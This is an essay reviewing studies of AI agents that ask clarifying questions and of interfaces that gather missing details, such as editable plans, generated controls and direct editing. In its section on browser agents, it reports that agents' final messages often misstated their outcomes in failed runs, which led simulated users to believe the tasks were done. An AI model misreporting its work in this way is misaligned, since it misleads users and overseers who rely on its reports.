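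Training can improve how well agents ask questions. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, 0.3 points for each relevant question and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it earned more points for the share of gaps it had found. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks.

Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, the public leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3, compared with 9.7 for GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.0, compared with 38.3 for Opus 4.6. The scores are probably percentages of tasks completed, but they may not be comparable with the April results, because the older text beside the leaderboard lists Opus 4.6 at only 24%. Even so, the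 improvement within the leaderboard is large enough that the April figures no longer describe the best agents.

### When an answer is worth most

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much agents gain from asking. They deleted one or two details from tasks that agents could otherwise do, or at least get well into, and ran the incomplete versions to see what happened. The details were of four kinds:

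- **Goal:** what to produce. "Write the summary" doesn't say for whom or how long.
- **Constraint:** the rules to follow. "List top customers" doesn't say what counts as top.
- **Input:** what to work from. "Use the latest dataset" doesn't say which one or where it is.
- **Context:** background knowledge. "Send the report to the team" doesn't say which team.

The agents could ask a simulated user for the details deleted from the tasks. On a set of short jobs with software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 completed all of the original tasks. With details missing, it completed 47% without asking and 78% when it could ask. Being able to ask raised its score by more than 40 points when a constraint or an input was missing, but didn't help when only context was missing, because it already got 92% of those tasks right.

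Asking more questions didn't always help more. On the same jobs, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 points from being able to ask, though GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and gained nothing. On a set of office tasks that agents found hard even with full instructions, asking added only four to seven points.

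Users can influence how many questions an agent asks by telling it how available they are. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was ready to answer or that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. It asked 266 questions when the user was ready and 124 when the user was busy. Asking raised its score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the ready user and by 16.7 with the busy one. Telling an agent you are busy therefore reduces interruptions but also prevents some useful questions.

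Vague wording may be worse than leaving a detail out. Pu and colleagues observed that a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong choice, whereas an agent whose prompt didn't mention a file might notice that it needed one.

Gulati and colleagues took 84 of these incomplete tasks and varied when the agent received the missing detail. A message from the user supplied it at a set point in the work, without waiting for the agent to ask. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts.

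| When the detail arrived | Goal, short tool jobs | Input, short tool jobs | Goal, software repair | Input, software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80 | 57 | 83 | 83 |
| 10% of the way through | 78 | 46 | 86 | 100 |
| 30% | 50 | 36 | 81 | 92 |
| 50% | 44 | 36 | 67 | 79 |
| 70% | 39 | 32 | 81 | 79 |
| 90% | 39 | 25 | 71 | 75 |
| Never | 40 | 33 | 46 | 63 |

In the short jobs, supplying a missing goal helped almost only at the start. Those jobs took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came at the first or second action. The benefit of supplying a missing input fell more slowly, perhaps because an agent can find some data sources on its own.

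In software repair, even an answer that came 90% of the way through was better than none, so the paper's summary is too broad in claiming that any answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, which is probably why some scores were higher than those for the complete request. On office tasks, the timing of an answer that supplied a missing goal made no reliable difference.

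The agents timed their own questions poorly. In 100 sessions each on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. These models are about a year old, so current agents may time their questions better.

When an agent should ask a question depends on what the prompt leaves out. An agent can ask what a report is for before it opens a file, but it may not detect that a column has two possible meanings until it has read the column. If a user wants few interruptions, it makes sense to settle at least the goal at the start, before there is finished work that the answer could force the agent to redo.

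### The same tasks in users' own words

All of these experiments removed details from a carefully written task. People also change the wording, add their own conditions and ask to see things before the agent acts. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to include all of this in *PersonaCUABench*. They gave browser agents 74 tasks. For 38 of them, the agents had to find information on live websites. For the other 36, they had to do something, such as book a stay or send an email, on copies of real sites where nothing had real consequences.

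GPT-5.6 Terra played the users. It took the part of 44 invented people, each with a profile of 37 attributes such as age, income, patience and skill with technology. They fell into four groups: experts, older adults, young adults and practical people with a deadline. Each run went like this:

1. The simulated user received a profile and the original task, and wrote a request in that person's own words. Its instructions said that leaving things out was fine.
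2. The agent saw only this request. It could ask up to five questions, and the simulated user answered in character.
3. A program or another model checked the result against the original task, which the agent had never seen.
4. The simulated user rated the result from one to five.

Li and colleagues also gave every agent the original task, word for word. On average, the nine models met 68.9% of the requirements with the original wording and 44.1% with the users' wording, a relative fall of 36%. Each model's score fell by between 28% and 45%. The newest models did worse too, with GPT-6 Astra falling from 67.5% to 43.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 from 67.8% to about 47%.

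Experts' requests scored highest, at 0.504, and older adults' scored lowest, at 0.402. The profiles are invented, so the scores are weak evidence about real older people. But they show that an agent's score can depend about as much on who is asking as on which model runs it.

Part of the fall comes from grading agents against the original task even when they did what the user asked. In one task, an older user wanted to hire someone on a freelancing site but asked to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent anything. The agent prepared an offer of $1,800, left it unsent and said so. It scored zero because the original task was to send the offer. In another run, the original task named three businesses, but the user asked only for a gym nearby. The agent found a different gym, which satisfied the user but met none of the original task's requirements.

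### What went wrong after the request

Li and colleagues sorted the 1,230 runs that scored below the original request by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share of these runs |
|---|---|
| The agent acted on what the user had said but still got a requirement wrong | 59.9% |
| The agent missed only requirements the user had never mentioned | 17.1% |
| The user had asked to review the work or finish it themselves | 11.2% |
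| The agent stopped before the last step on its own | 9.7% |
| The agent ignored something the user had said | 2.1% |

Omissions are more common than they first appear, because a run in the first row could also include one. By Li and colleagues' more detailed counts, in about a third of all these runs the agent missed something the user hadn't mentioned. The percentages are also shares of runs, so a run that lost a tenth of its score counts as much as one that lost everything.

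Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is following the user's words through a long series of actions. I doubt this is the whole explanation, because the same agents did much better with the original instructions, which they also had to follow through a long series of actions. Something about the users' wording must have made the tasks harder or changed what counted as success.

Vague requests are a likely cause. Li and colleagues counted a requirement as mentioned if the user had clearly implied it, and as acted on even if the agent had misread it. One user asked for a simple dinner from a shop's two-for-one offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak, with bacon or sausage, which met three of the four requirements. But the user wanted a dinner, not a list of options, and rated the answer two out of five. A clearer request might well have prevented this, so the 59.9% may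 include failures that better prompts could fix.

The sorting is also uncertain. Two people checked part of the set and agreed with the model 88% and 85% of the time on whether the user had mentioned a requirement. But the model labeled 83% of the requirements as mentioned, so two judges would often agree by chance. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.47 for one person and 0.20 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

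Agents also sometimes misreported what they had done. Their final message didn't match the outcome in 45% of failed runs on information tasks and 26% of failed runs on action tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 12% and 14%. Simulated users believed the agent had done the job in 56% of failed action runs. That fell to 27% when they could see what had changed on the site. Someone who asks an agent to book a table therefore has reason to check that the booking exists.

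### Making GPT-6 Astra ask first

Requiring the agent to ask questions did not raise its score. Li and colleagues reran all the tasks with GPT-6 Astra, using the same opening requests but requiring at least one question before it acted. It asked in every run, up from 38%, and took about nine more steps per run. Its score on the users' requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could easily be chance.

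With the original wording, the forced question seemed to do harm. GPT-6 Astra's score on action tasks fell from 0.583 to 0.472, though on only 36 tasks. Five tasks went from success to failure, and one went from failure to success. In all five failures, the simulated user had answered with a condition that wasn't in the task, such as a year for which the site had no data, and the agent followed that condition and then couldn't finish.

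Showing GPT-6 Astra the user's profile didn't recover the loss either. It wrote longer answers for experts and shorter ones for older adults, and the shorter answers met fewer of the requirements. The agent adapted to the type of user, but a profile doesn't include what the user wants from a particular request.

The questions were often poor. In the main experiment, the nine models asked 609 questions, and only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 15%. Across all nine models, another 53% were about something the user had already said, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the repeated questions may have been sensible checks before an agent sent or booked something, but they couldn't bring in missing details.

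Agents didn't always meet an omitted requirement after asking about it. On information tasks, they asked 33 times and then met the requirement 10 times. They did better on action tasks, meeting it 14 times out of 20.

Questions had much less chance to help in the browser tasks than in Pu and colleagues' experiment, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the large gains they found. Pu and colleagues deleted details that often mattered a great deal, and their simulated user had those details ready and answered only questions about them. In the browser tasks, many runs failed for other reasons, most questions weren't about the missing details, and some answers were wrong. Under the rule for when to ask, a question isn't worth asking if it has little chance of fixing the mistake. The instruction "Ask me at least one question" raises the number of questions without raising that chance.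 None of these experiments tested a more specific instruction, such as "before you book, check the date and the total price with me".

### Whether simulated users answer like people

In all the experiments where an agent could ask questions, a language model answered them, and people answer differently. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, objected less when things went wrong and often rated the agent more generously.

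In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try an agent for online shopping tasks. Simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points, far more than the 1.3-point change after GPT-6 Astra was forced to ask questions.

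These differences could bias the results in opposite directions. If real people say less at the start, the true drop may be larger than the measured fall from 0.689 to 0.441. But Li and colleagues told their simulated users that they could leave things out and mustn't copy the original task, which may have made them less forthcoming than most people. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

The forced-question result is more doubtful, and it probably understates how much asking helps. In the main experiment, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the site had data only for 2024, so all four runs failed. A real traveller would know the date of the trip and would be using a booking site with current data.

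By contrast, the stand-in colleague in HiL-Bench is more helpful than a real person would be. It always has the right answer and keeps answering however many questions it gets, whereas in one health study most people didn't directly answer the chatbot's questions. Asking a real person probably helps less than asking these ideal helpers, which brought large gains, but more than asking did in the browser tasks, where it brought none. It should help more when users have firm facts to give, such as a date or a budget, and less when they haven't decided what they want.

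In the browser experiment, the simulated user also could not reply once the agent had finished. A real customer could have read the unsent $1,800 offer and replied "send it", so the run that scored zero would have needed only one more message.

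## Interface designs that collect missing details

Forcing an agent to ask a question didn't raise its score in the browser experiment, partly because few of its questions were about the missing details. Designers have tried to collect those details by changing what the user sees. A train ticket website requires a date before it takes an order, but a chatbot's text box accepts incomplete requests.

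### What an empty text box hides

People looking at an empty text box can't see what the chatbot can do. In *DuetUI*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had 12 people design their ideal tool for planning a trip or moving to a new city. They could talk to a chatbot, describe screens for a program to build, or sketch them. Eleven had trouble because they didn't know what the AI could do, and some avoided sketching because they doubted it would understand their drawings. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, uncertainty about what models can do remains a problem, even though they have improved a great deal.

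The box also doesn't show users which details to include. In *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 907 pieces of prompting advice and example prompts from six tools that design app screens from written descriptions. They sorted the details worth stating into four levels, from the purpose of the whole product down to the look of a single button. A beginner who types "a modern checkout page" has probably thought about very few of these details, and may not realise that designers use "modern" for several different styles.

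Even after the reply arrives, the user can't see what the chatbot assumed. Someone who asks for a "professional dashboard" and gets one with a dark background can't tell whether the tool took "professional" to mean dark, copied a common layout or picked the colour for no particular reason. Park and colleagues cite a study in which designers spent more time working out what a tool had made than improving the result.

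### Questions and plans before the work starts

According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users of ChatGPT's deep research feature in late November 2026 described the result they needed and could choose websites or files. ChatGPT then proposed a research plan, which the user could edit before the search began. The user could also interrupt the research to change its focus.

ChatGPT "may ask" clarifying questions before starting its research, so users can't count on getting any. Members of OpenAI's forum said in 2025 that it asked them questions before starting, so questions seem to have been a more prominent part of that year's version.

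Gemini works similarly. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes a plan with two buttons, "Edit plan" and "Start research", and a wait of usually five to ten minutes. In June 2026, Google's product page still presented a plan as the first step.

Google's team deliberately chose to show users a plan rather than ask them direct questions. In a podcast transcript on Metacast, a team member explains that users often don't know what to look for, so the plan lets them learn a little about the topic and make corrections. In the example, the plan for a question about food lists aspects such as which additives are allowed and what the labels must say. Someone who had never thought about labels could then decide whether to include them. The team's top tip for users was to edit the plan.

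Sridhar and Selvan (2025), in *How Deep Research Works*, compare the plan to an analyst explaining an approach before starting. They also wanted to use it to warn people that they weren't using ordinary chat, since waiting five minutes for a joke or a weather forecast would be silly.

An editable plan partly replaces a follow-up instruction such as "tell me what you've assumed before you start". It also prompts the user to set limits on scope, the detail most often missing from the researchers' questions in the study by Wen and colleagues. For the study's test question about bleeding after a tonsil operation, a plan listing "treatments for coughing up blood" would have shown the wrong guess before the search began.

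But a plan helps only if the user can see the wrong guess in it. "Build the quarterly table" looks fine whether the agent means calendar or fiscal quarters. It is also easy to press "Start research" without reading the plan. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the chatbot has presented its understanding, and the user's click still counts as accepting it.

Coding agents can examine existing code before asking the user for missing details. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and then proposes a plan without changing anything. If a task has several reasonable approaches, Claude can ask the user multiple-choice questions, which Anthropic says it does especially often in plan mode. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has a similar mode in which it can pause its research to offer a choice or ask where a hidden settings file is, as Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*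 explains.

Exploring before asking should produce better questions, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 in the database tasks by Trinh and colleagues. An agent that asks all its questions as soon as it gets the request misses most of that benefit.

Multiple-choice questions are quick to answer and save the user from finding the right words. Microsoft recommends something similar in its style guide for companies that build customer-service chatbots. The chatbot should confirm what the customer wants ("You need to reset your password. Is that right?") and offer buttons to keep the conversation on track. It should also ask whether the customer forgot the password or fears that someone else has it, since a stolen password is more urgent.

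Microsoft's guide advises designers not to annoy customers with needless questions "unless misunderstanding the request could cause damage". This is close to the rule for weighing the harm of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of asking. The advice is sensible, but Microsoft doesn't explain how a chatbot should recognise that a misunderstanding would be damaging.

Some users find these steps tiresome. The developer Armin Ronacher (2025) never really used Claude Code's plan mode because early versions kept asking him to approve its actions. He had already given the agent every permission, so his approvals added no new information. He does have the agent ask him clarifying questions, which he copies into a text editor and answers there, then revises the result until he is reasonably happy with it. He had spoken to people who really liked plan mode, but Amp, another coding agent, was removing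 its own.

*Stop Guessing, Start Asking*, a blog post by the software consultancy Very Good Ventures, recommends Claude's multiple-choice questions for large pieces of work but not for small, clear ones. A programmer who wants one missing safety check added to a function doesn't need to answer a series of questions first. The post recommends open conversation instead for half-formed ideas, because a fixed set of choices can feel restrictive to someone who is still deciding what they want.

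These sources provide little evidence about what ordinary users gain. Selvan reports that people accepted the wait for Gemini's research better than the team had feared, but he was describing his own product. The OpenAI and Google help pages give no figures on how many people edit their plans or whether those people get better reports. The companies could test this by showing some users a plan and starting the research immediately for others, then comparing how often each group has to ask for a second report.

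### Menus and buttons made for one request

Users who write a plan or answer questions still have to read prose. Another approach shows the missing details as controls, like the settings in a photo editor. *Prompt Middleware* (2023) proposed software that sits between the screen and the model and turns the user's selections into a prompt. An expert could write good instructions once, and users would choose from them by clicking.

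Fixed controls have an obvious weakness. A chatbot takes requests on any subject, and no designer can prepare a useful menu for all of them. Drosos, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Prompt Middleware*, therefore had a model write the menu after reading the request. In one of their examples, a user pastes in a long spreadsheet formula and asks for an explanation:

1. One model reads the request and produces three groups of options: how detailed the explanation should be, which parts to focus on and what the user wants to learn.
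2. It selects a choice in each group, and a second model writes an explanation based on them.
3. The user changes a choice, for example by clicking "troubleshooting" as the thing to learn.
4. The second model immediately rewrites the explanation.

The user can also type something like "I am a novice programmer trying to learn" to get more controls, which then apply to the rest of the conversation. These controls replace written constraints, particularly those about purpose, reader and level of detail. The user only has to recognise the right option, whereas the tenant in the landlord example typed the constraints out.

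Drosos and colleagues tested this with 16 people who already used AI tools at work, most of them regularly. Participants did six tasks, such as understanding some code or learning how to check whether two things are correlated, with up to seven minutes for each. They did half the tasks with generated controls and half with a fixed set covering options such as expertise, length and tone.

Most participants preferred the generated controls, with a median preference of 2 on a scale from 1 (generated) to 7 (fixed). They also felt less need for further control with the generated controls, rating it 2.75 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.44 for the fixed set. But they found the generated controls slightly more demanding in a direct comparison, and they rated their success at the tasks about the same with both. The fixed controls seem to have been more helpful for one task, explaining Python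 code.

Participants often couldn't predict what a control would do. Changing the level of expertise also changed the number of examples, and changing the length sometimes changed which products the chatbot recommended. One person saw no real difference between "beginner" and "intermediate" until they asked for a longer answer. Several people resorted to clicking each option in turn, which is quicker than rewriting a prompt but is still trial and error.

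Drosos and colleagues did not include an ordinary chatbot for comparison because people in an earlier survey had strongly wanted more control, but that doesn't show that having control improves the result. The experiment therefore gives a reason to prefer generated controls to fixed ones, at least as a matter of taste, but provides very little evidence about whether either is better than typing.

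Microsoft has since turned the design into free software that developers can add to their own chatbots. Microsoft acknowledges in *Promptions helps make AI prompting more precise with dynamic UI controls* that people struggled to predict the effects of the options. Another Microsoft page credits the design with "lower cognitive load and improved task completion", but the study found neither.

DuetUI goes further by building a whole screen around the task. In the paper's example, a user named Harry types that he wants to go to Barcelona. The system first offers buttons for the type of trip, and he chooses to travel alone. It then asks how he wants to get there and what his budget is. He chooses to fly and skips the budget question because he doesn't know yet. Next, the system shows an editable profile of his preferences and a row of cards for the steps of the plan, and he drags the accommodation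 card ahead of the one for daily activities. After seeing some prices, he uses a slider to set his budget to €1,000.

The best part of the design is that Harry could skip the budget and set it after seeing what flights and rooms cost. People writing a careful prompt have to state their limits at the start, when they may not have any. Letting them wait helps with the gulf of envisioning more than a budget box on an opening form would.

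Xu and colleagues had 24 people complete three everyday tasks with DuetUI and the same three with Stitch, a Google tool that designs app screens through chat.

| Average | DuetUI | Stitch |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 188 seconds | 195 seconds |
| Time spent prompting | 20 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Length of a typed prompt, in Chinese characters | 25 | 56 |
| Clicks and other inputs | 11.4 | 2.6 |
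| Usability score, out of 100 | 73.7 | 63.5 |

With DuetUI, people wrote less and clicked more, and the difference in total time could easily be due to chance. The saving in prompting time is also a little uncertain. The 20 seconds reported for prompting as a whole is probably an average per prompt, because the first prompt alone took an average of 25 seconds. DuetUI's users went through nearly three times as many rounds, which could have offset much of the saving.

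Stitch is also an odd tool to compare DuetUI with. One participant said that DuetUI gave them the plan, while Stitch designed a program they would have to use to make one. Someone planning a trip would more likely ask ChatGPT. A model also simulated the airlines and booking sites, so the test couldn't show whether the controls lead to a better holiday.

Participants liked being able to correct the system as it worked, and 20 of the 24 said they would use it every day. Others felt pushed to follow its reasoning. One complained that its "forced sense of structure" spoiled the pleasure of browsing, and another said it made simple tasks more complicated.

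Generated screens also make testing harder for the companies that offer them. A designer can check every page of an ordinary booking site, but can only sample the screens a model might produce. *GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that learns from designers' corrections to such samples. The 12 designers who tried it preferred its results to those of a system that had only examples and written guidelines. The study was about whether screens matched a designer's intentions, and a screen could do that yet still give users no way to enter the one detail they care about.

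### Selecting and editing the output

Some details are easier to point at than to describe. In a chat, a user who wants to replace one word in the third sentence has to say which word, ask the chatbot to leave everything else alone, and then check that it did. *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) lets the user select the word and type "synonym".

The program works like this for text:

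1. The user selects a phrase in the document, such as "a White Rabbit", and types "add description of its tail".
2. The program sends the model the selected phrase and the rest of the document, with a blank where the phrase was.
3. The model rewrites only the phrase.
4. The program puts the new phrase in the gap and highlights it. The user can undo the change.

The rest of the document stays the same because the software prevents the model from changing it. In an ordinary chat, the user can only ask the model not to change anything else, and the model may not follow that instruction.

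Users can also drag things into a prompt. When working on a drawing, someone can type "draw a black line from here to there", then drop a petal onto "here" and a point on the page onto "there". The program then turns the instruction into a button they can reuse.

In the experiment, 12 people edited text, code and drawings with DirectGPT and with a copy of ChatGPT. Both used GPT-3.5. DirectGPT did much better on most measures:

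| Average per task | DirectGPT | Copy of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 56 seconds | 1 minute 57 seconds |
| Number of prompts | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Words per prompt | 6 | 20 |
| Participants' rating of how close they got, out of 5 | 4.84 | 3.89 |
| Tasks that reached the three-minute limit | 8% | 35% |

On code tasks, participants were still faster with DirectGPT, but they got about equally close to the target with both interfaces. Code has names and a fixed order, so a programmer can write "the first inner loop" and be understood. Several participants found it much harder to refer to a place in a long passage of prose.

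The study shows that pointing is a good way to give an instruction the user has already worked out, but not that it helps people work one out. Participants saw exactly what to change, with the relevant words marked in yellow or a finished picture to copy. Three-quarters of the tasks were also local edits, which suit DirectGPT. For changes to the whole document, such as putting a story into the future tense, all participants went back to typing without selecting anything.

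The comparison also put chat at a slight disadvantage. The copy of ChatGPT didn't allow new conversations, so an early mistake stayed in the history. Laban and colleagues found that starting afresh can help a lot. All 12 participants had used both ChatGPT and programming languages. A current model would probably follow "change only this word" much more reliably than GPT-3.5 did, but it would still have to work out which word the user meant.

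The participants' comments suggest that highlighting changes makes them quick to check, a benefit that better models won't necessarily provide. With the chat version, one person said it was "basically impossible" to check that the model had changed only what they asked for, because it returned the whole text each time. People also stopped writing "please" and "thank you" with DirectGPT, and one explained that it felt more like a tool than an assistant.

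Part of this design has reached ordinary products. Gemini's deep research keeps the finished report open beside the chat, so the user can read a section and ask for changes without scrolling back and forth. Selvan credits the idea to Anthropic's Artifacts feature.

Editing the output takes very little effort, but it only works when the user sees the mistake. If nobody thought to write a paragraph, nothing in the document shows that it is missing. Someone who fixes one sentence by hand may also leave another that now contradicts it.

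### Assumptions and memories the user can correct

When a chatbot states its assumptions in a sentence, the user has to type a correction. The system built by Park and colleagues shows the assumptions as separate items on the screen. It breaks a request for an app into statements about the app's purpose, style, features and parts, and the user can change any of them before the design appears. The system then examines the design and lists how each statement was carried out. If "trustworthy" led to blue buttons and old-fashioned lettering, the user can object to the lettering. The system also shows which statements affect one another and where they conflict.

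In a comparison, users felt more in control of what they were asking for and better able to interpret the result. This finding covers only users' impressions, and it comes from designing screens, where a request breaks down into parts quite naturally, while a request for a retirement toast might not.

Some of the generated controls do the same job. The options preselected by Drosos and colleagues' system were guesses about the user, and two participants realised they could use them to find and correct assumptions in their prompts. Others said the options showed them alternatives they hadn't considered. A list of assumptions therefore helps someone who can't say what is missing, because they only have to spot what is wrong. The list replaces the tenant's last line, "list anything you still assumed", and has the advantage of appearing before the letter.

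A long list of assumptions can take longer to read than it saves. In the earlier example, a stated assumption took five seconds to read and saved nine on average, because the guess had a 30% chance of being wrong. If that chance were only 2%, it would save 0.6 seconds. A screen with two doubtful guesses and four safe ones takes 30 seconds to read and saves about 20. A screen with only the two doubtful ones takes ten seconds to read and saves 18. Drosos and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their users' comments and suggest offering a few important options first, with more on request.

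This depends on the chatbot listing the right two guesses. A model won't list a guess if it hasn't detected the gap that the guess fills, and the agents in Wen's study usually showed no sign of detecting what was missing.

Saved preferences spare people from making the same choices again. In the survey by Drosos and colleagues, several of the 38 respondents asked for a way to save their options, and a participant in the experiment described typing the same context into prompt after prompt. The researchers' system could keep a control for the rest of a conversation. Microsoft still lists saving and sharing sets of options between conversations as a problem to solve.

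ChatGPT's memory already carries details between conversations, but some are out of date, like the old trip to Singapore. If the interface showed the remembered fact beside the request, such as "Near you: Singapore", the user could change it before getting a list of restaurants. Some participants in the experiment wanted something like this because they felt they couldn't control how the chatbot used their data without seeing which data it was using.

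DuetUI also guesses preferences from what people do. When Harry, an invented user, looks at rooms near the Sagrada Família and sorts them by price, the system infers that he cares about the church and has little money to spend. It recommends cheap attractions nearby, and he is pleased. A real user might have been looking at that area because a friend lives there. In the user study, the system missed one person's preference for a particular kind of exercise, and Xu and colleagues note that people often only partly explained such misses, which made them hard to detect.

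When a guess was clearly out of date, several people preferred to start the screen over. One had switched from adopting a dog to adopting a cat, and another from flying to taking the train. An editable list should make starting over unnecessary, but only if the user trusts that changing one item will update everything that depended on it.

### The landlord letter on four screens

None of these studies tested a letter like the tenant's, but it is fairly easy to work out what each design could offer after the tenant types "Write a letter to my landlord about the broken boiler."

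| Design | What the tenant might see | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions first | "Does your landlord know? No / Yes, I phoned / Yes, I wrote" | The two phone calls | Anything the chatbot doesn't think to ask |
| Generated controls | Buttons for "repair only" or "repair and money off the rent", and a choice of tone | A demand the tenant never meant to make | The dates, unless there is a box to type them in |
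| Editing the draft | A finished letter. The tenant selects "as I wrote last week" and types "phoned on the 4th and 12th" | A mistake the tenant can see | An invented law that looks real |
| A list of assumptions | "The flat is in England." "Nobody in the flat is very young or ill." | The country and the baby, which the careful prompt left out | A guess the chatbot doesn't realise it is making |

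The list of assumptions looks the most useful here, because it could bring up the two facts the tenant didn't think to mention. It may be the slowest to read, though, and a tenant with no heating might skip it.

For this letter, one question and two assumptions would probably be enough. The chatbot could ask whether the landlord already knows, since the answer changes the whole letter, and show its assumptions about the country and the household so the tenant can correct them. The tenant could then fix the wording in the draft. Sliders for friendliness and length would add little, because the tenant can judge both by reading the draft.

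No interface design would give the chatbot better information about housing law. A menu of legal clauses might make the problem worse by making an invented clause look as if a lawyer had checked it.

### The argument over chat

The oldest argument against the text box comes from Ben Shneiderman, who coined the term "direct manipulation" for software in which people act on visible objects and can undo their actions. Such software replaced typed commands for most users about 40 years ago, and Masson and colleagues argue that chat has brought back the problems those commands had. Users again have to describe an object instead of pointing at it, and they can't undo a mistake, so it stays in the conversation.

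Masson and colleagues also call conversation a poor metaphor for writing prompts, because it encourages people to instruct a chatbot as they would a person, a habit Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed in beginners. This complaint has less force with current models. Park and colleagues object that a text box doesn't show people what to specify and that the result doesn't show how the model interpreted the prompt. Their criticism has lasted better, because both problems remain even with a very capable model.

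Google's Deep Research team recommends starting simply. In *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research*, Aarush Selvan tells users "Don't overthink it", since they can change the question or the plan later. People with a vague idea can begin immediately, without filling in a form about things they haven't decided. Very Good Ventures also recommends open conversation when someone is still exploring.

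The text box is also flexible and gives people only one thing to learn, as Drosos and colleagues acknowledge even though they built an alternative to it. People usually have to choose between tools that are easy to learn and tools that can do a lot, as with spreadsheet formulas and the programming language behind them. With plain language, they can make both simple and complicated requests in the same place. A screen that changes with every request is less familiar, and one DuetUI participant said it would be unnerving to find a completely different interface each time they opened their phone.

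The two sides are closer than they seem. Deep research, the generated controls, DirectGPT and DuetUI all start with a typed request and let the user keep typing. They change the next step, where an ordinary chatbot would either answer or ask a question in prose. A short request with one likely meaning needs no extra step, so a good design would show menus only for the few messages that need them. The system would still have to recognise which requests are incomplete, and controls don't solve that problem.

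These designs weren't tested on the people most likely to struggle with an empty text box. DirectGPT's participants were aged 20 to 34 and could program, DuetUI's were aged 18 to 31 and recruited through a university's social media, and those in Drosos and colleagues' experiment already used AI at work. Microsoft, by contrast, advertises Copilot to anyone with a Windows computer. One DuetUI participant liked the menus but said, "I'm worried my mom couldn't use this."
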